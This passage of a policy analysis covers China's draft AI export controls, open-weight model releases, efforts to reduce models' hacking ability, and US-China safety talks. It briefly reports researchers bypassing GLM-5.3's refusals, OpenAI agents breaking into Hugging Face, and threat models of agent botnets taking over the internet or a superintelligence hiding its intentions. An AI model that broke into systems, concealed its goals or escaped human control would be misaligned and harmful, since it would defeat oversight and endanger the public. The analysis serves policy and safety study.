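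The draft would ban the export of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous by altering their genes or by passing them repeatedly through cells or animals, but none of the AI items that Akin lists covers a model's knowledge of biology. The draft could therefore bar a company from selling a laboratory method abroad but leave it free to publish a model that explains something similar.

Two other items depend on training data. Companies could not export a model that was trained on what China classifies as "core data" and is offered as a service, and would need a licence if they had used "important data". The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes this second, broad category as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A model would be exempt from the second item if important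 data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and it met several other conditions, or if the important data was legally available to the public. It might still need a licence because of its size or ranking.

### How the draft treats an open release

If Moonshot finished a model with 3 trillion parameters and wanted foreigners to use it, the model's treatment under China's proposed export controls would depend on how they got access. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces in full the answers in which MOFCOM explained this.

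| What Moonshot does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, a website or a programming interface | No export licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign bank's servers | Ordinary export licence |
| Runs it on Moonshot's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence or similar |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence or similar |
| Lets people share weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

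MOFCOM says that the easier procedures would essentially let a company export as soon as it reports. Moonshot would still need an ordinary licence to give one foreign bank a private copy of its weights, even with a contract and a known address, but it could release them to everyone after filing a report. The bank could then download the same weights without anyone's permission.

The exemption for published technology makes sense because requiring a licence cannot undo a file's release. According to Akin, the exemption covers even items on the banned list. A company still could not legally be the first to publish a banned attack tool, because the automatic licence applies only to technology that needs a licence, not to banned technology. For ordinary large models, the draft makes first publication easy, and that is the decisive step.

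### Registration, DeepSeek and MiniMax

Under one part of Announcement 48, which took effect at once, companies have had to register with MOFCOM since 16 October before they export any of the listed technologies. The requirement also applies to exports they had already begun. Companies must decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list. They must register when they sell a technology to foreigners or allow them to use it, and when a foreign buyer takes over the technology's owner. The takeover rule recalls the case of Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Beijing later forced the companies to undo the deal.

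The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases, though the announcement does not explicitly list publishing weights as something to register. At least two companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, seem to have registered their open releases. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that both had finished the procedure.

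The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) called this an approval. The Chinese wording in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* is weaker, and says that the companies completed registration, open release and licensing for use abroad. Registration is separate from an export licence, so the announcement does not show that anyone in the ministry judged the models safe. The account was also trying to reassure companies that business could continue as usual. Still, the two companies completed the procedure within six days, which suggests that the ministry was not using it to delay releases.

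Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, 19 days after registration began, although it has 800 billion more parameters than the proposed limit. ChinaTalk had predicted that companies might hurry to publish large models before the final rules arrived, since those models would then already be in the public domain. Moonshot may have done that, or it may have finished the model in October.

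### After comments closed on 15 November

The ministries had apparently not issued a final version by early December. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a state media commentary by a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, confirmed shortly after the deadline that the consultation had ended. It defended the draft and repeated the promise of automatic licences for open releases. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December, though the firm seems to have written the note before comments closed.

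Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies have to register but do not need the new licences. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely yet on the easier procedures, which the final text could change. If the ministries dropped the automatic licence for open releases, the rules, which now have little effect on publication, could block the open release of the next Kimi model.

Other parts of the government sounded more worried in November. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. Ding and Anderson report that one of its officials wants companies to build in security while they develop a model. This approach would suit open models particularly well.

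The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not bind ministries, but it makes it easier for officials to argue for stricter rules.

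### Protecting technology or preventing misuse

MOFCOM's stated concern is misuse. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a ministry spokesperson warned that non-state actors or malicious organisations could use some of these technologies against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. The bans on malicious code and on techniques for altering pathogens fit this concern.

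Much of the rest looks more like an attempt to keep valuable technology in China. The draft also covers chip designs, solar panels and methods for coordinating more than 10,000 AI chips, none of which is needed to attack a hospital. Charles Li of the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber capabilities as strategic assets. ChinaTalk counts the rules on large models among those that seem mainly meant to protect intellectual property.

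Xi sees the two aims as closely connected. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, he said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". Several of the exemptions also fit both aims. For example, when a foreigner uses a model through an app, the company keeps its secrets and can cut off anyone who misuses the model.

The automatic licence for open releases fits neither aim, since it lets competitors study the weights and criminals run the model in private. The simplest explanation is that Beijing still wants the benefits of open models but is preparing in case it changes its mind. Thorbecke takes this view in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, arguing that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply but is not doing so. Similarly, according to ChinaTalk, registration will give officials better data for deciding what to license. No earlier revision of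 the catalogue came with a registration requirement.

This seems the best reading of the draft, and it fits the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the power to close is useful only if officials use it before a dangerous model is released. They would need to know that the model was dangerous, which they cannot learn from a form about recipients and intended uses. Requiring companies to submit test results with each registration would help more than any of the three thresholds. Announcing the power long before using it may also lead companies to rush to publish.

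### What the companies have held back

In mid-November Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had introduced its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The motive was probably commercial, although they describe the decision alongside safety measures at other companies. Alibaba makes money when customers use its cloud, and it had also withheld the weights of Qwen 3.6 before Beijing proposed any rules. The draft rules would not have stopped it from publishing the new model. Alibaba also plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which few customers could run themselves. Attackers cannot download the model whatever the motive, but Alibaba could reverse a commercial decision as quickly as it did with Qwen3.8.

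Tencent's decision looks more like a safety measure. The company reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that month that models' cyber ability, "and soon the bio ability", would become great enough to do real harm. Weakening a model does not bring in customers, and it may annoy security companies that wanted to use it for defence. However, Tencent also had a reason to avoid falling under the proposed ban on attack tools.

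Ding and Anderson present the companies' restraint as following the government's proposal, but Moonshot must have decided earlier to leave cybersecurity data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The model was on sale a week after Announcement 48, far too soon for Moonshot to have chosen new data and trained a model that large. Moonshot may have heard what was coming, because officials had consulted the industry while drafting the rules. It may also have been responding to the US Treasury secretary's threat of sanctions in July, or to concern about misuse. There is no public evidence of which motive led to the decision.

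Z.ai took a different approach with GLM-5.3, carrying out a security review and warning organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights. The warnings were probably the most useful step, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whatever people do to the model. But Z.ai released the model with its hacking ability largely intact. The company has been more cautious with GLM-5.4, whose weights it was still withholding in late November.

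Ding and Anderson mention no similar step by DeepSeek, even though hackers particularly like its models. If one major company keeps publishing capable models without such precautions, attackers can use those instead.

### Testing the reductions

As described earlier, Anthropic's researchers tested Z.ai's safeguards and easily got around GLM-5.3's refusals. Two weeks of hardening had changed the model's refusals much more than its capabilities.

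Tencent's and Moonshot's approach of filtering training data could last longer than refusals, though material on hacking is harder to filter out than material on biology. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no method can eliminate the risk.

A good way to test Moonshot's claim would be to give Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro the same recent software flaws. If K3.1 Pro did worse despite being the better programmer, the omission would have worked, at least on the model as released. Testers would then fine-tune K3.1 Pro on hacking material and measure how much time and money it takes to catch up with K3. It would also help to know whether Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro from scratch or continued from K3, much as Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2. If Moonshot continued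 from K3, K3.1 Pro would probably retain much of what K3 had learned about hacking.

Even a successful reduction would leave attackers with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which are already public.

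## How American and Chinese decisions combine

An attacker can download the best open model, whichever country it came from. If every American company stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the best open model would still be Kimi K3.1 Pro. If only Chinese companies stopped, open models would probably reach each new level of ability nearly four months later than they do now. A longer delay would require restraint from both countries, and eventually from some others.

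### The highest releaser

One country's restraint lowers the open frontier only to the level of the next-best publisher:

**open crossing date = closed crossing date + shortest lag among the countries still publishing**

Suppose a closed model first reaches some dangerous level on 1 January 2027. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot published its weights, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. If those lags hold, a Chinese open model reaches the dangerous level on 6 March and an American one on 25 June. Withholding weights would then delay the first dangerous open model by 111 days if only Chinese developers did it, and not at all if only American developers did.

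People also keep the models they already have when labs stop publishing new ones. If the Chinese labs had stopped on 3 December, K3.1 Pro would have remained the best open model until an American one caught up. Claude Fable 5.1 reached K3.1 Pro's score around the start of September, so at Ergo's lag an American open model would do so in late February 2027.

The American lag might grow or shrink if Chinese labs stopped releasing open-weight models. Some American developers build on Chinese models, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, and they could fall further behind without new ones. But the lag could fall almost to zero if a leading American company released the weights of its best model to take over the market the Chinese labs had left.

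American opponents of restriction rely on this logic. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules penalising open models would cede leadership in them to other countries. R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. These objections hold only while the best open models are Chinese.

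### If a third country publishes

No third country is close to matching the United States or China from scratch. Hedlin cites a count of significant AI models developed in 2025: 59 in the United States, 35 in China, and one each in France and the UK. If the best third country were a year behind the closed frontier, which is only a guess, an open model would reach the dangerous level in the example on 1 January 2028.

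That date is probably optimistic, because a third country could start from a model that is already public. Z.ai needed about two months to turn the base of GLM-5.2 into the much more dangerous GLM-5.3. A well-funded lab in Japan or the Gulf could try the same with K3.1 Pro. Many governments want their own AI. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Some of these cover only chips or data, and most will never approach the frontier. But if the United States and China both stopped publishing, the best of the others would have the market for new open models to itself.

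### Four courses

The table applies the same example to four things the two governments might do. Preparation time is the time between the closed model and the first open model of equal ability.

| Course | Open crossing date | Preparation time | Countries that depend on open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep releasing | 6 March 2027 | 64 days | Keep getting cheap models close to the frontier |
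| China closes, America opens | 25 June 2027 | 175 days | Keep their old Chinese models and wait longer for new American ones |
| Both require tests above a threshold | 1 January 2028, if a third country is a year behind | 365 days | Get new models only if they pass |
| Restriction after a serious incident | 6 March 2027 | 64 days | Lose new releases suddenly |

These dates use a measure of general ability. For hacking, the lag of four to seven months that AISI reports would put the crossing between May and August 2027 if both countries keep releasing. Preparation time is also shorter if the closed developer keeps its discovery secret for a while or doesn't let defenders use the model.

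China could move towards the second course under the export rules it proposed in October. Vivek Chilukuri, in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, reads the draft rules as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long-standing support for open models. For now, the promise of automatic licences suggests that Beijing is not making that shift.

If Beijing did stop the release of Chinese open models, Singapore could keep running the Qwen model that its Sea-Lion is built on, but for improvements it would have to wait for American open models or pay for a closed one. Some customers dislike closed services because the provider holds their records, whereas a government that runs its own model keeps them itself. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* gives the example of a copyright case in which a federal judge ordered OpenAI in January to hand over 20 million de-identified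 ChatGPT conversations stored on its servers.

In India, Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that open weights prevent one government from switching off another country's AI overnight. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open models uncritically are replacing one dependency with another. Both are right, because nobody can switch off a downloaded model, but a country that cannot train its own still depends on someone else for the next one.

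Joint testing gives defenders the most time, but it would hurt countries without a frontier lab more than the table shows. Hacking ability depends heavily on general coding skill, so a strict limit on hacking ability could also block the release of the best open coding models. Hospitals and software companies in those countries would then have to buy closed models or use older open ones.

The tests would also have to identify dangerous models reliably. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) points out that an open model allowed under a badly set threshold spreads worldwide. If both countries used the same flawed test, both could officially approve and publish the same kind of dangerous model.

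Hedlin thinks the United States could make joint standards easier to reach by publishing its own frontier open models. Both governments would then have something comparable to give up, and Beijing would have less reason to see an American proposal as an attempt to cripple Chinese companies. Hedlin also wants Washington to share methods for removing dangerous abilities, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Sharing the methods seems worthwhile whatever else happens. Publishing stronger American models to gain bargaining power is riskier, because those models would stay public even if the negotiations failed.

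### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the Washington summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

The summit produced two agreements on AI. The governments set up a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, and they agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet's passage on AI, which does not mention open weights. Chip export controls were not on the agenda either, according to The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?*

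Trump ruled out anything more ambitious. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him saying the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and leads China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half".

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives the same aim. This is the part of the talks most relevant to open weights, but exchanging advice on testing does not commit anyone to withhold a model that fails.

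At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Trump also told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, but he did not say what they were.

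The incident channel could still help with open models. If American investigators found that a Chinese model had helped someone attack a power company, they could tell Beijing before Moonshot or Z.ai published a stronger one. It would help more if each government also warned the other before a company published a model above an agreed level. The joint test results on Kimi K3 came out only four days before the weights did, which left little time to act on them. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

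### Amodei and Qian on how large a lead is enough

In Anthropic's July reply, Amodei said that safety testing would need to be global, which follows from the rule about the highest releaser. An American test protects nobody if a Chinese lab publishes a model just as capable as the one that failed the test.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

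Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Anthropic has committed to do this unilaterally. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the incident channel and repeated that the United States should keep its export controls while it pursues coordination with China.

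Amodei thinks the American lead limits what the second step can achieve. If American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible.

Amodei writes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. The estimates given earlier put open models two to ten months behind the closed frontier, and only Trump's figure would cover an extra year. China may also have stronger models that it hasn't published. On these estimates, democracies can't delay that long on their own without giving up the lead, so the third step matters much more than its place at the end of the list suggests.

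Slowing down American companies could even leave defenders with less time to prepare for open models. Suppose the companies delay the closed model in the earlier example by 60 days, to 2 March. If Chinese labs are mainly copying, their open version also slips by 60 days, to 5 May, and defenders still get 64 days. If Chinese labs are working independently, the open model still arrives on 6 March, and defenders get four days. The actual number is probably between four and 64. Companies could avoid much of this problem by giving defenders early access to the finished model during the delay, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

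Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, objected in ChinaTalk in December that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington, "How far ahead is far ahead?", and none had a clear answer. They seemed to assume that a larger lead is always better. On that assumption, the United States can always find a reason to extend its lead before it regulates the pace of its own progress.

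Qian thinks the fear of losing to China rests partly on poor evidence. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips and memory. Prominent Chinese researchers have returned home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

The objection to an unlimited lead is good. Anyone who wants a larger lead before slowing down should say how many months they need and what they would do with them. But Qian's evidence is more reassuring about who will win a race than about the danger from open weights. If China always stayed a few months behind, it would still release open weights with each dangerous capability a few months after that capability first appeared.

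The dispute is mostly hypothetical for now, because Trump opposes any slowdown. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

### Alexander's case for waiting

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander says he would rather not fight open models before they have done serious harm. He argues that people resent even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster, but demand action and often overreact after one happens, citing examples such as the September 11 attacks and COVID-19. He concludes that campaigning for a ban in advance would fail.

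Alexander therefore supports early action only where waiting for the first "foreshock" would be too late. An AI takeover is such a case, because a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. Criminal hacking would not justify early action, because it would cause billions of dollars in damage and lead to a ban long before the internet collapsed. Alexander is less comfortable about bioterrorism, but expects a small attack to come before a huge one.

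Alexander also sees value in open models, arguing that if AI becomes central to the economy, people who own their models will be freer than people who rent them on a company's terms. Alexander would be shocked if defenders prevented even a small disaster, but thinks they deserve the chance to try.

The political prediction is plausible. Breaking Defense (2026) also predicts that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack would make abrupt, heavy-handed rules more likely, possibly including limits on distributing models. But an attack on computers may not be enough to prompt such rules. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro six days after CrowdStrike described Vapor Panda's hacking campaign, and neither government stopped the release. Alexander could fairly reply that the campaign was spying and killed nobody.

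Governments also have to know that an open model was involved. That may be hard to establish, since even CrowdStrike could not identify one of the two models used in that campaign.

### Models already released and the size of the first disaster

A ban after the first disaster would freeze open models at the level they had reached by then. In Mozilla's fitted trend, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. Suppose the first serious attack came a year after open models crossed the threshold. At that rate, the best open model could by then handle tasks more than eight times as long as the first model to cross it, and that more capable model would remain available after the ban.

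Waiting therefore makes more sense for hacking, where repairs gradually make an old model less useful, than for biology, where defence is much slower.

Alexander's argument also assumes that the first disaster will be small. If attacks are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of the first few is catastrophic is:

**chance of a catastrophe = 1 − (1 − share of attacks that are catastrophic)^number of attacks before governments act**

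Suppose, for illustration, that one attack in 50 is catastrophic. If governments act after the first attack, there is a 2% chance that they have waited too long. If they need five attacks to be convinced, the chance is almost 10%. The share of attacks that are catastrophic would probably rise as models improve. It may be low enough in hacking to justify waiting, since most attacks affect a limited number of organisations. Nobody has a good estimate for biology, where a single catastrophe could kill millions.

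In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues), which examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

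The attention to distributors is particularly relevant to open models, because sites like Hugging Face do not need a treaty to remove versions altered for misuse. Publishing predictions in advance may also make it harder for governments to dismiss a real warning as a freak event.

Governments that decide to wait could still draft the restriction now. China's draft export rules would provide most of the legal framework if they did not promise automatic licences for open releases, but the United States has no equivalent designed for open models. If the two governments began negotiating only after an attack and took six months, Chinese labs could publish several more flagship models during that time. Moonshot alone published Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro within about three months.
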